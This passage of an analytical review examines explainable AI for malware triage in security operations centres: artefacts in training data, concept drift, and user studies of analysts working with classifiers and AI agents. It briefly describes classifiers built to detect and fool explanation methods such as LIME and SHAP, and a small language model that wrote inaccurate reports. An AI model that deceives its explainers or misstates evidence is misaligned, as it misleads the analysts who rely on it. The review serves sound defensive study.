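By 2019, researchers had published attacks against five of the six methods that Warnecke and colleagues compared. The sixth, LEMNA, was an exception only because nobody had tried to attack it. One attack made gradients, integrated gradients and relevance propagation return arbitrary explanations for almost unchanged images. Another worked against LIME and SHAP, which query the classifier with unrealistic copies of an input. A model built to deceive can detect these copies and give different outputs for them than for real inputs. Warnecke and colleagues concluded that most of the methods they compared are unsuitable for unsafe environments. This is a problem for malware classification, where the inputs come from criminals.

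Someone who alters malware to change its explanation has to keep the program working, a constraint that doesn't apply to images. Still, Alharbi and Syed report that AL-Essa and colleagues made small changes to memory-analysis data and got different SHAP and integrated-gradients attributions, even where the predicted label stayed the same. Sampling noise may account for some of the change in the SHAP attributions.

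Defences against manipulation have had limited success so far. Bhusal and colleagues' detector, PASA, adds noise to an input and measures how much the prediction and the attribution change. It learns the normal range from untouched inputs and rejects any input outside it. On two large image collections, it beat earlier detectors of its kind by 14% and 35% on average. When the team also attacked the attributions, PASA's detection performance fell by 25% to 30%, though it still beat the alternatives. It is also weaker against attacks that make very small changes. A detector of this kind can only warn that an input looks manipulated; it doesn't recover the true reasons for the prediction. Alharbi and Syed leave manipulation out of their planned evaluation and list it as a limitation.

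### What can be done about it

The simplest remedy is to use a method with access to the neural network, which in most SOCs means that the vendor has to run it. This removes the randomness and most of the delay, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanation is faithful. Fan and colleagues give the example of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using any classifier. As an explanation method, it would be perfectly stable but would explain nothing about the classifier. Integrated gradients likewise returns the same list every time for a given baseline, but changing the baseline may change the list.

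Where only the scores are available, a SOC or vendor can average many runs. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred runs. A hundred runs of LIME on the Drebin features take about three seconds, at 31 milliseconds each, while a hundred runs of LEMNA on bytecode would take 19 hours. Averaging removes only random error, so it doesn't correct the problem if every run queries unrealistic files.

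Li and Gadyatskaya suggest combining different explanation methods to spare analysts confusion. Shokouhinejad and colleagues merged the rankings from their two best explainers, and the classifier's accuracy on the resulting subgraphs was modestly higher at every size. But if two methods disagree because they define a missing feature differently, their average matches neither definition.

Readable models avoid this problem because a linear model's full list of weights shows exactly what it uses, so there is no need to test the explanation by removing features. Bhusal and colleagues recommend such models for data with few features, but Anthony and colleagues found a loss of accuracy with larger feature sets. Retraining also remains a problem. When several features carry the same information, as Drebin's text-message strings do, retraining can divide the weight among them differently, so the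 explanation can change even though it is faithful each time.

Nti (2026), in *EGAMA-RC*, proposes to put instability to use. The August 2026 paper describes a triage system that accepts low-risk verdicts automatically and sends the others to an analyst, and it says that files with unstable explanations take a different route from files with stable ones. To measure stability it compares the top $k$ SHAP features of a file, $T_k(x)$, with those of a slightly altered copy $\tilde{x}$:

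$$J_k = \frac{|T_k(x) \cap T_k(\tilde{x})|}{|T_k(x) \cup T_k(\tilde{x})|}$$

Nti's system records explanation stability only for later inspection and does not use it for routing. Its gate uses the classifier's confidence, the entropy of its prediction, the margin between the two most likely classes and two measures of disagreement among several models. With two classes, the margin and entropy checks are redundant, because the minimum accepted confidence of 0.90 implies a margin of 0.80 and an entropy of 0.47, which already meet the gate's minimum margin of 0.20 and maximum entropy of 0.50.

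The gate automatically accepted the verdicts on 93.1% of 152,000 test samples from three datasets, and 99.86% of those verdicts were correct, which leaves about 190 errors. On the hardest dataset it accepted only 60%, of which 97.2% were correct. These results support referring uncertain verdicts to people, but they provide no evidence about unstable explanations.

Nti measured stability in one experiment, under a deliberate attack on a neural network. The top ten features before and after the attack overlapped by 98.75%, while the network changed its prediction in 12.5% of cases. Feature selection had left only 15 to 20 features on that dataset, which makes the overlap less impressive, since two random lists of ten out of 15 would share about seven. The result also suggests that explanations can stay nearly the same when verdicts change, which is the opposite of what a stability gate needs.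 Justifying such a gate would require evidence that verdicts with unstable explanations are wrong more often than other verdicts of equal confidence.

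## Is what the classifier used evidence of malice?

Suppose the explanation for the example file is perfectly faithful, and the classifier scored the program 0.95 mainly because it was compiled recently. The analyst then knows what the classifier used, but this hardly helps them decide whether the program is malware, because developers compile harmless programs every day.

A property $z$ is evidence of malice to the extent that it is more common among malicious files than among benign ones. The likelihood ratio measures this:

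$$\mathrm{LR}(z) = \frac{P(z \mid \text{malicious})}{P(z \mid \text{benign})}$$

An analyst who learns that a file has the property multiplies the odds that the file is malicious by this ratio. Suppose engineers trained the classifier on last year's malware and on benign programs from older computers, so that 90% of the malicious files but only 5% of the benign ones have a recent compilation date. The ratio in their data is 18. In the SOC's organisation, where employees often install new software, 75% of benign files have a recent date, so the ratio is only 1.2. The date is an artefact, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with malice.

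A score of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. If the classifier treated the date as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 18, correcting that ratio to 1.2 lowers the odds to about 1.27 to 1, a probability of 56%, before allowing for how rare malware is. A test set from the same collection would have the same bias, so the classifier could do very well on it without anyone noticing the problem.

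### How artefacts get into the data

Researchers rarely collect malicious and benign files in the same way. Vitale, Caballero and colleagues point out that studies reporting almost perfect malware detection assemble their labelled data in different ways, so it is unclear how much the results depend on the dataset. Warnecke and colleagues also found artefacts in the systems they rebuilt.

Compilation dates may be a real example of a feature that a classifier uses but that isn't evidence of malice. In *Design and Development of a Human-Centered Explainable Malware Classification System*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, Ali (2026) trained six models on 618 static features of 2,000 files, half of them malicious, from the 2018 EMBER dataset. The best model reached 97% accuracy. On 200 test files, SHAP ranked compilation time first for all five models trained on labelled files. The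 best model's SHAP values summed to its output to within 0.000005, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show whether a compilation date is evidence of malice.

Ali treats the agreement between models as a reason for confidence, and correctly explains that malware authors often falsify the date. A date far in the future would deserve attention, but the ranking doesn't show that the models relied on impossible dates, since a tree can just as easily split the files at an ordinary one. The five models also don't provide independent evidence, because they were trained on the same 1,400 files. If the malicious and benign halves come from different periods, all five can exploit the difference. Comparing the dates in the two halves, then retraining on files from matching months, would show how much of the result depends on this difference.

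The machine that runs a file can also leave traces in the logs. In *Debugging Malware Classification Models Based on Event Logs with Explainable AI* (2023), Gwak, Wakodikar and colleagues trained random forests on counts of events that Windows records while a program runs, such as opening a file or reading a registry key. They had already removed one obvious artefact. File paths in the malware logs contained "HarddiskVolume2" because the malware ran in a virtual machine, while those in the benign logs, which came from physical computers, contained "HarddiskVolume3".

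A model trained on one team's first dataset, with 700 malicious and 699 benign programs, had a suspicious accuracy of 100%. TreeSHAP showed that the model recognised benign programs by their zero counts for every kind of file and registry event, although ordinary applications use files and the registry constantly. Windows had generated events faster than the logging software could save them, so new events had overwritten old ones. After the team improved the logging and collected the benign logs again, accuracy was 99.6%.

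The second dataset, 148 malicious and 148 benign PowerShell scripts, also gave 100% at first. Here the explanations pointed to four kinds of file event that were far more common in the benign logs. The team suspected the machines and collected all the logs again in one shared environment. The table gives the average number of events per script:

| Event | Benign, before | Malicious, before | Benign, after | Malicious, after |
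|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query extended attributes | 78.9 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| File-system control | 235 | 23.4 | 34.7 | 35.6 |
| Query security settings | 293 | 31.8 | 46.4 | 48.2 |
| Create a file name | 244 | 33.2 | 51.9 | 151 |

Three of the four differences almost disappeared. When the team then used several environments for both classes, accuracy fell to 85%, which is probably a better estimate of what the model can do. The 99.6% for the first dataset is more doubtful than Gwak and colleagues suggest. They describe collecting only the benign logs again, so the malware may still have run on a different kind of machine. The model's 11 most important features also include all four events in the table.

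Compilers and packers also leave traces. A file's header gives the version of the linker, the tool that assembled the program, and that version may be rare among the benign files in a dataset simply because few of their developers used it. Packing is a more difficult case because it is more common in malware, but legitimate companies also pack programs to protect their intellectual property and prevent licence abuse. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) tested static classifiers on packed Windows programs. When the malicious and benign training files used different packers, the classifiers associated particular packers with malice. With better training data, they could distinguish packed malware from packed benign software, but not reliably when the packer was not in the training data. For the example file, a bar for high entropy could therefore reflect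 something about the program or merely about the packer.

The same study found that six products on VirusTotal were detecting packing rather than malice. EMBER2024's labels come from antivirus products, so if five of them wrongly detect a harmless packed program, the dataset labels it as malware. A classifier that makes the same mistake is then scored as correct.

Explanations can reveal wrong labels. Gwak and colleagues examined scripts that their model had misclassified and found one labelled malicious that only prints a sentence. Another clears the event logs, which both attackers and administrators do. The team removed such scripts from the training data. Removing the first is reasonable, but removing files because the model's predictions differ from their labels can also remove malware that the model cannot recognise.

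### Weight on bytes that do nothing

A raw-byte network can depend on parts of a file that have no effect on what the program does. In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) applied integrated gradients to a version of MalConv that reads the first megabyte of a program. They used an empty file as the baseline rather than a file of zeros, because the network gave the file of zeros a 20% chance of being malware. They then added up the attributions of the bytes in each part of a malicious program.

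The code section had a large influence on MalConv's classifications, but the headers that describe the program had more. MalConv also gave weight to the DOS header, which is left over from an older operating system and has only two fields that modern Windows reads. In a small test, changing header bytes that don't affect how a program runs made the network miss most of the malware. An explanation that highlights such bytes may be faithful to the classifier, but it gives an analyst nothing to investigate.

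The conclusion in the paper's abstract that MalConv learned nothing meaningful from the code and data sections is too strong, given the code's large influence. Headers also contain useful clues, such as whether a section is both writable and executable. Most bytes in the DOS header are the same in every Windows program, so they can't help separate malware from benign software. But they can still receive an attribution, because the method's baseline is an empty file rather than a typical benign program.

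### Discovery or artefact?

A classifier trained on many thousands of files may find a pattern that no analyst has noticed, so an unfamiliar feature is not necessarily an artefact. In *SoK*, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2023) describe a case in which it was hard to tell whether the features were artefacts. They trained a network on 135 features of PDF files, with 99.6% accuracy, and showed the top ten features from eight explanation methods to a security expert with more than ten years' experience.

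SHAP's list included `author_dot`, which appears to count the full stops in the document's author field. The expert had never considered this a sign of malware but found it interesting. They asked for examples of files where it had helped and for an explanation in words. The ranking is compatible with two explanations. One criminal toolkit may fill in the author field in a distinctive way, or the benign PDFs may have come from a few organisations whose software leaves the field empty.

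The expert's intuition is not a dependable test either. The expert would have used only the methods that ranked the average position of images first, although it is not obvious why image position should indicate malware. Other methods gave weight to the number of letter-size pages, which may well depend on where a document comes from.

Removal tests can't show whether a feature is evidence of malice, because they measure whether the classifier used it, and classifiers use artefacts too. A maintainer has to measure the likelihood ratio on malicious and benign files that were collected in the same way. For `author_dot`, these could be PDFs that reached one company by email in the same months. If the feature is still several times as common in the malicious files, it is useful evidence there, even if nobody can explain it. If the ratio falls to about 1, the feature is an artefact. In the second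 event-log dataset, queries for extended attributes failed this test. They were about 50 times as common in the benign logs as in the malicious ones before the team collected the benign logs again, and slightly less common afterwards.

A second check is to retrain the classifier without the feature and test both versions on files from a new source. A discovery should improve accuracy on the new files as well as the original collection, whereas an artefact should help only on the original collection. If other features carry the same information, removing one will change little in either case. Reading the files that have the feature, as the expert wanted to do, can then reveal why they have it. If a toolkit used by criminals fills in the author field, that would be a real sign of malware, but only while they use that version of the toolkit.

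### Human and machine reasons

*Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (Aonzo, Han and colleagues, 2023) used an online game to compare a classifier's reasons with an analyst's. The players, 72 novices and 38 experts, each had an hour to classify 20 Windows programs, 11 of them malicious, from sandbox reports that started out blank. They could reveal up to 15 groups of information about each program, such as its imports or network activity. They lost a point for each non-empty group they revealed, so their choices showed what they considered worth knowing. The researchers also trained a random forest and a convolutional network on 21,944 reports and gave them the same 20 programs.

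Experts classified 16.1 programs correctly on average and novices 13.7, while the random forest got 17 right and the network 16. The models reached roughly the experts' accuracy with different information. These are the top five groups, leaving out antivirus results, which the models did not receive:

| Rank | Experts | Random forest | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network activity | Resources | Resources |
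| 2 | Processes | Services | Sections |
| 3 | File system | Header metadata | Network activity |
| 4 | Signature | Network activity | Runtime libraries |
| 5 | Registry | Signature | Header metadata |

Resources are the icons, menus and other data stored inside a program. Both models ranked them first and the experts ranked them last. Aonzo and colleagues looked for a reason and found that malware often hides other programs or large blocks of data there, so resources could be evidence of malice that analysts neglect. The models' ranking could also be partly an artefact of how the files were collected. The malware came from VirusTotal, while the benign files came from one clean Windows 10 machine on which the team had installed many software packages. Ordinary icons and menus may therefore have helped the models recognise installed applications rather than harmless programs in general.

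The rankings also measure different things. The human rankings are based on how often players gave up a point to open a group, while the model rankings are based on SHAP values from models that received every group automatically. An expert who can settle a case from the network activity has no reason to give up a point to see the resources.

In a second test, the models classified files using only what leading experts had looked at. With the experts' seven favourite groups, each model got 5 of 13 programs right, while the experts got all 13. Coin flips would get five or fewer right 29% of the time, so this is weak evidence for Aonzo and colleagues' claim that the models did worse than guessing. The experts had often opened three groups or fewer, and the software filled the gaps with the most common values, so the models were judging reports that were partly made up. In cross-validation on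 the large dataset with the same seven groups, the models' areas under the ROC curve were 0.95 and 0.97, so they can evidently use evidence about behaviour when they have it.

Experts can also draw on knowledge from outside the report. Both models missed a piece of adware that contacted a malicious domain. Every expert who classified it correctly had looked at the network activity, where the domain's name appears, and could have searched for it online. The models couldn't look it up. But experts also make mistakes about behaviour. Most of them misclassified a harmless shortcut tool that intercepts keystrokes, as some spyware does. If a model relies on a feature that analysts don't, that is therefore a good reason to test the feature, but it doesn't show that the feature is an artefact.

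### How evidence expires

Real evidence can also lose its value. Suppose that 80% of malware but only 20% of benign software lacks a valid signature, which gives a ratio of 4. If criminals obtain more certificates and the malware figure falls to 40%, the ratio falls to 2. The explanation won't show this change, because until someone retrains the classifier, the example file will get the same score and the bar for the missing signature will be the same length.

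This kind of change is called concept drift. Alharbi and Syed cite a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which the F1 score of an Android classifier trained on one year of data fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months. The drop may be slower for Windows programs, since EMBER2024 reports that its boosted trees withstood several weeks of drift. Studies that split old and new files at random hide the problem, because the classifier then trains on files from the period it is supposed to predict.

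#### Flagging unfamiliar files

Conformal rejection compares each new file with earlier ones and withholds trust from those that fit badly. Transcend (2017) and its successor Transcendent (2022) introduced it for malware, and Alharbi and Syed use it for the drift warning in their combined triage record. The method first gives every file a non-conformity score $a$, which is higher the less typical the file is of its predicted class. A simple choice for a malicious verdict is 1 minus the classifier's score. It then computes the share of $n$ earlier malicious files, kept aside for calibration, that were at least as atypical:

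$$p(x) = \frac{\lvert \{\, i : a_i \ge a(x) \,\} \rvert}{n}$$

The example file's score of 0.95 gives a non-conformity of 0.05. If 400 of 1,000 calibration files score 0.95 or lower, $p$ is 0.40. With a limit of 0.10, the system would keep the verdict. If another flagged file scores 0.72 and only 70 calibration files score that low, its $p$ is 0.07, and the system would mark it for manual review.

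The limit on $p$ has to suit the alert threshold. If the threshold catches 95% of the calibration malware, the other 5% scores below it, so every flagged file has a $p$ of at least 0.05 and a limit of 0.05 would never reject one.

This version can also miss unfamiliar files. In Alharbi and Syed's design, the check uses only the detector's score, not the file's features directly, so a completely new kind of program that scores 0.99 looks typical and passes. The warning is still useful for identifying files whose classification is unusually uncertain.

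Alharbi and Syed also plan to compare each week's files with an earlier reference period. One of their measures, the population stability index, divides the values of a feature or score into bins. If $r_b$ is the share of reference files in bin $b$ and $w_b$ is this week's share, the index is

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_b (w_b - r_b)\,\ln\frac{w_b}{r_b}$$

If the share of unsigned files rises from 20% to 40%, the population stability index is about 0.20. The rise shows that the mix of files has changed, but not that a missing signature has become weaker evidence of malice. Employees may have installed more software from small developers. To measure the new likelihood ratio, the maintainer needs recent files with reliable labels.

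#### Explaining what changed

A warning about drift is more useful if it identifies the cause. CADE, a 2021 method, trains an autoencoder to place files of the same class close together in a compressed space. It flags a file that lies far from every known class and lists the features most responsible for the distance. Unlike an ordinary attribution, this list explains why the file looks new rather than why it looks malicious.

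Dream (2025) explains drift in Android malware classification in terms of behaviours, and uses the explanation to help update the classifier. For Windows, Guldemir and colleagues (2026) applied integrated gradients to a drift score and compared the capabilities that capa found in familiar and drifted files. Alharbi and Syed report that the behaviours differed more clearly in some malware families than in others. A file can therefore look new to a classifier even though the program behaves much as before, for instance because its author changed compilers.

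Rules make it easier to see how a classifier changes over time. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) divided the EMBER2024 data into time windows, trained decision trees on six malware families in each window, and compared the trees' rules. Suppose the feature importances in one tree are 0.5 for entropy, 0.3 for imports and 0.2 for the signature, and in a tree from two months later they are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The correlation between the two lists is −0.95, and a maintainer can see that the signature has replaced entropy as the most important feature.

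The most reliable configuration tested used fixed two-month windows and a correlation between features. It was the only one in which greater drift accompanied a greater loss of accuracy for every pair of families. This result is encouraging, but the best of several configurations may do less well on new data, and the correlation between drift and accuracy loss can be positive but weak. Retrained trees may also switch between features that carry the same information, so a change in the rules does not always mean that the malware has changed.

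Jurečková and Jureček (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis*, avoided part of this uncertainty by creating artificial variants of six malware families, so they knew which feature values had changed. They learned rules from the original samples and from the variants, then compared the two sets of rules to identify the changed features. Real malware authors may make quite different changes.

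### When the top features have no behavioural meaning

Suppose the three longest bars for the example file are for the compilation date, the linker version and the size of a header field. In Alharbi and Syed's record, this explanation would count as not interpretable from the available features. The analyst should still take the score as seriously as the classifier's track record in that SOC justifies. In the earlier example, 16% of alerts were real, and this list doesn't make the alert on the example file more likely to be real, because the score already takes these features into account.

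Closing the alert because the reasons look silly would also be a mistake. A classifier that relies on an artefact can still be right about a particular file. But if the maintainer confirms that the compilation date is an artefact, the score deserves less weight, as in the fall from 95% to 56% at the start of this section.

Software that presents every feature as suspicious makes it harder to see whether the classifier used evidence of malice. Ali's system attaches stored descriptions to the top features and has a small language model write a report from them, but an analyst would be better off with the list of features alone. In one report, the model described a linker version as typical of malicious code. It also described relocation data and debugging information as suspiciously present, although the values it had received for them were zero, meaning that the file had neither.

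Alharbi and Syed present explanations as a guide to inspection rather than as evidence in themselves. In this case the list of features gives little guidance, so the analyst has to start instead with a sandbox run, the file's source and its prevalence in the organisation. If these don't settle whether the file is malicious, the analyst should escalate it and send the list to the maintainer, who can measure how common the features are in the organisation's benign software.

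## Do explanations improve analysts' decisions?

An explanation may not make analysts more accurate or faster, even if it reports exactly what the classifier used and the classifier used good evidence of malice. To find out, researchers have to compare analysts' decisions with and without explanations, and few have done so. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, reviewed more than 300 papers and classified 75 of them in detail. Of the literature they reviewed, 58% offered explanations to the people who use a model's output, but only 14% included a user study, and the median study had eight participants. In 17 cases, the researchers had not specified who the explanations were for.

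### What would count as improvement

An explanation improves decisions if analysts get more of them right, or get as many right in less time. It should also help analysts rely on the classifier selectively, accepting its verdict when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Accuracy alone doesn't capture this, because an explanation can raise accuracy just by making analysts agree more often. Let $a$ be the share of verdicts that are correct, $r$ the share of correct verdicts that analysts accept, and $w$ the share of wrong verdicts that they accept. If the only choice is between malicious and benign, the share of correct decisions is

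$$A = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

If an explanation is merely persuasive and raises both $r$ and $w$ by 10 percentage points, accuracy changes by $0.10\,(2a-1)$. In an experiment where 80% of the verdicts are correct, accuracy rises by 6 points. In the SOC from the earlier example, where 16% of alerts are real, the same explanation lowers accuracy by 6.8 points. An explanation that improves accuracy in a laboratory study could therefore reduce it in deployment.

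The difference $r - w$, or reliance gap, is a better test because an explanation that only persuades analysts leaves it unchanged. Studies should also report missed malware and false alarms separately, since a missed intrusion can do far more harm than spending ten minutes on a harmless file.

Analysts' satisfaction and stated trust don't measure whether explanations improve their decisions. A clear, confidently worded explanation can please an analyst just as much when the verdict is wrong, and an analyst who trusts a tool more will probably accept more of both its correct and incorrect verdicts.

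### What analysts say, and what they do

*An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools* (Oesch, Bridges and colleagues, 2020) reports that six analysts from US Navy SOCs liked two tools that often misled them. The analysts used each tool for 75 minutes while the researchers attacked a simulated network of about 1,000 addresses. One tool was a commercial malware detector that scored files from network traffic on a scale of 1 to 10. The other, Situ, scored how unusual network activity was.

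The researchers counted a false conclusion whenever an analyst mistook harmless activity for an attack. On average, false conclusions made up 28% of an analyst's findings with the malware detector and 57% with Situ. Yet the analysts were more positive about Situ. When the researchers asked whether they would use the tools at work, all of the comments on Situ were positive, compared with about 92% of those on the detector.

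The analysts also wanted to know more about the scores. The detector always reported 100% confidence, which made one analyst doubt it. The researchers had explained Situ's scores beforehand, but only one of the six analysts later claimed to understand how the tool calculated them. Some did not distinguish unusual from malicious activity. A better explanation might have prevented some of these mistakes, but no group in the study received one.

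In *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022), Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten people who worked in or supported a SOC about SHAP and LIME. Most had a master's degree. Each participant saw an alert from a hand-written rule that detects a network scan, then a similar alert from a neural network, shown with no explanation, with LIME and with SHAP. The explanations listed the three features with the highest scores.

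Participants thought neither kind of alert was faster to analyse, but that the neural network's alerts required more knowledge. One said SHAP and LIME would speed up the work and showed features "I never would have thought of checking". Many wanted more information about the model as a whole than either method provided. Eriksson and Grov had expected analysts to want such details hidden, so this result changed their plans.

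It is unclear whether the explanations would have led to better decisions. The three features in the SHAP table had scores of 0.18, 0.14 and 0.09, so they seem to account for only 5% of the table's stated total of 8.2. One was a time-to-live value of 254, which depends on the sending computer and the number of routers along the way. This value may well be an artefact of the network where the training traffic was recorded. A participant could welcome this information and still make worse decisions by using it.

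*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of opinions, has the same limitation. It surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 analysts (nine first-level, eleven second-level and four third-level). Participants wanted indicators they could act on, next steps and context from their own organisation. Few mentioned using detailed feature scores during live work.

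Rastogi and colleagues drew a curve from the interviews in which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls when there is too much. They rated statements for trust and complexity and averaged the ratings, so the curve shows what people said about trust, not when they relied on a tool. Participants were also willing to accept less accurate output if its explanation seemed relevant and supported by evidence. The researchers present this as a reason to provide explanations, but it is also a warning that a good explanation can make analysts tolerate a worse classifier.

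The same paper reports a pilot in which analysts triaged ten alerts with either basic explanations or explanations adapted to their role. Average time was 4.1 minutes with the basic explanations and 3.3 minutes with the adapted ones. The paper doesn't give the number of participants or report how many decisions were correct. Analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time with the adapted explanations and 64% with the basic ones, but this measure also counts it as a match when an analyst trusts a model that is confident and wrong.

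### Correct decisions without good reasons

In the SOC that Moosmann and colleagues studied, analysts worked without any AI assistance, so their results provide a useful baseline. They got 83% of their decisions right but seldom gave a valid reason. Four of the six cases were false alarms. All 12 analysts recognised a scheduled vulnerability scan as harmless, and eight could explain why. Eleven correctly dismissed an alert about developers' network traffic, but only one gave a valid explanation. Some admitted that the traffic had just felt normal. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who would give good reasons.

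On alerts like these, even a perfect explanation could raise accuracy by only 17 percentage points. There is much more room to improve the reasons analysts give for their decisions, which matter when another analyst takes over a case or a customer asks why the SOC closed it. But analysts can paste a written explanation into the ticket, which could make their reasons look better without improving their understanding. To guard against this, Moosmann and colleagues had three people assess whether each reason showed an understanding of the case and whether another analyst could use it. The assessors rejected answers that merely repeated the alert.

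Correct answers are also hard to establish. The paper's summary lists one case, involving Windows connectivity checks, as a trivial false alarm, but a footnote describes it as a true alarm because the machine should never have produced that traffic.

### Experiments with a comparison group

The nearest thing to a direct test comes from a vendor. For Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Microsoft recruited 167 outside security analysts to test its own product, an AI agent that judges whether emails reported by employees are phishing. Each analyst classified 25 emails and could earn more by being fast and accurate. The trial assigned them at random to three groups:

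- 52 analysts worked through the emails in random order, without the agent.
- 56 saw the agent's verdicts and could read a short rationale for each. The emails that the agent called malicious came first.
- 59 had the emails in this same order but did not know that an agent was involved.

The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono introduced some by reversing the verdict on certain emails and replacing the rationale with one that suited the new verdict. Every analyst's queue included one harmless email judged malicious and one malicious email judged harmless.

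The table shows how often analysts' decisions matched the agent's verdict. The group without the agent never saw these verdicts, so its figures show how often analysts would have reached the same answer anyway.

| Agent's verdict | With the agent | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Not malicious, wrong | 46% | 17% |

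For malicious verdicts, the reliance gap was 34 points in both groups, so the agent's output didn't help analysts tell its correct alarms from its false ones. For verdicts of "not malicious", the gap shrank from 48 points to 40, because analysts' agreement with the agent rose even more when it was wrong than when it was right, though both increases were large.

Analysts with the agent had higher overall accuracy, even though they missed dangerous emails more often. Each queue had 20 emails with a verdict of "not malicious", of which 19 were harmless and one was dangerous. On average, analysts with the agent classified about 16.9 of the 20 correctly, compared with 13.2 for those without it. They missed the dangerous email in 46% of cases, compared with 17% for those without the agent.

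Microsoft reports that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and closes every email it considers harmless, so analysts never see those emails. With 80% accuracy and a higher share of malicious emails, the figure falls to 3.1. Bono attributes 83% of the gain in both cases to the shorter queue and only 17% to the verdicts and explanations. When analysts reviewed all 25 emails, those with the agent took about 50 minutes and those without it took 57, but the difference was not statistically significant.

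Bono concludes that analysts add little by reviewing emails the agent has cleared, but they still caught 54% of the malicious emails among them. The paper gives the time per email in seconds, but its totals make sense only if the unit is minutes. If so, at the trial's error rate, analysts would spend a little over an hour reviewing cleared emails for each malicious one they caught. Some organisations would consider that time well spent.

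The trial cannot show what the explanations contributed, because no group was given the verdict without the rationale. The verdict was on the main screen, but analysts had to open a separate text file to read the rationale, much as the explanations in the Sandia pilot were behind a menu. The invented errors also made it harder for explanations to help. Bono made sure that no false rationale obviously conflicted with its email, but such a conflict might alert an analyst to a real mistake.

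#### Smaller experiments

An independent study by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, found that people and a language model did better together than either did alone. In Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, 34 people judged emails and 24 judged network traffic, first alone and then with an assistant, or in the reverse order for some of the email group. None of those judging traffic was a professional analyst. These are the F1 scores:

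| Task | People alone | Assistant alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Network intrusions | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Everyone in the network group worked alone first, so practice may explain part of the larger gain. Each person also judged only a few cases. The assistants were Llama 2 and GPT-4, which are much weaker than current models. Participants could question them, so the study tested a conversation rather than a fixed explanation.

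Tariq and colleagues also recorded when people changed their minds. In 28 cases, participants corrected a mistake after the assistant gave the right answer. In eight, they abandoned a correct answer for the assistant's wrong one, and in 14 they ignored correct advice. The advice therefore helped more often than it harmed, but participants did not judge it on its merits alone. In the email task, the odds of following the assistant were nearly five times as high when it gave a definite conclusion.

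The format of an explanation may matter too. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* describes a study by Rajhans (2026), who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. In the study, 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four kinds of explanation. A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the recommendation, for example that the alert would have had lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats.

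| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Short written rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence with optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, but both did better than the first two. The study had no group that received no explanation, so it cannot show whether any of the formats helped. Rajhans also doesn't report accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations, so the reliance gap is unknown. The study measures "trust calibration" with a questionnaire, which cannot show whether people trusted the system at the right times. Decisions that take 20 seconds are also weak evidence about investigations that take five minutes or more.

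None of these experiments gave analysts a suspicious file. Aonzo and colleagues' malware classification game used files whose correct classification was known, but it didn't show players a classifier's verdict or explanation.

### Assistants in working SOCs

Field data could show whether laboratory gains survive in daily work. The best-known figure again comes from Microsoft. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), Bono and two colleagues found that organisations that adopted Microsoft Security Copilot resolved incidents in 30.13% less time on average. They compared changes in resolution times at adopters with changes elsewhere, but acknowledge that unobserved differences prevent a causal conclusion. For example, an organisation that buys an AI assistant may hire more analysts in the same months. Faster resolution is also no improvement if analysts close more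 real attacks as harmless.

The independent evidence from the university SOC is more detailed but no more conclusive about time savings. Banstola and colleagues estimate that their assistant saved its heaviest users 30% to 50% of the time per ticket. They compared measured times with analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes, and had no control group. Analysts also chose which tickets to use the assistant for, and may have picked the ones where it would help most.

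The records show that analysts filed 35 of the assistant's 108 reports word for word, and that their verdict matched the assistant's in 72 cases. In seven cases, the assistant classified an alert as malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. Banstola and colleagues judged one of these a clear error by the assistant and the other six matters of judgement. Nobody independently checked the remaining tickets, so in some cases where the analyst and the assistant agreed, both could have been wrong. To reduce that risk, the researchers had given access only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced.

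Analysts asked the assistant to explain its reasoning on only one ticket, but asked for more evidence on six. Perhaps the report and the visible log of the assistant's steps already gave them enough explanation, or perhaps they cared more about the evidence than the reasoning.

Other field studies describe how analysts use language models, not whether the models improve their decisions. In the ten-month study of 45 analysts that Ndichu and colleagues summarise, 41% of the conversations with GPT-4 were one-off exchanges, and only some of the analysts kept using it regularly. Banstola and colleagues describe a study by Kramer and colleagues in which 18 analysts worked with summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries that a language model wrote alone often left out critical details or added errors, but analysts could reduce their effort by writing summaries with its help. The study provides evidence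 that this help improves reports, but doesn't establish whether it improves triage.

### When an explanation makes things worse

Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong. The 25 practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* ranked it above invented findings as a concern about language models. They worried most about missed attacks, because an analyst can review and discard a false alarm, but perhaps nobody will look again at an attack the model has dismissed. One practitioner thought developers should tune models to err towards false alarms.

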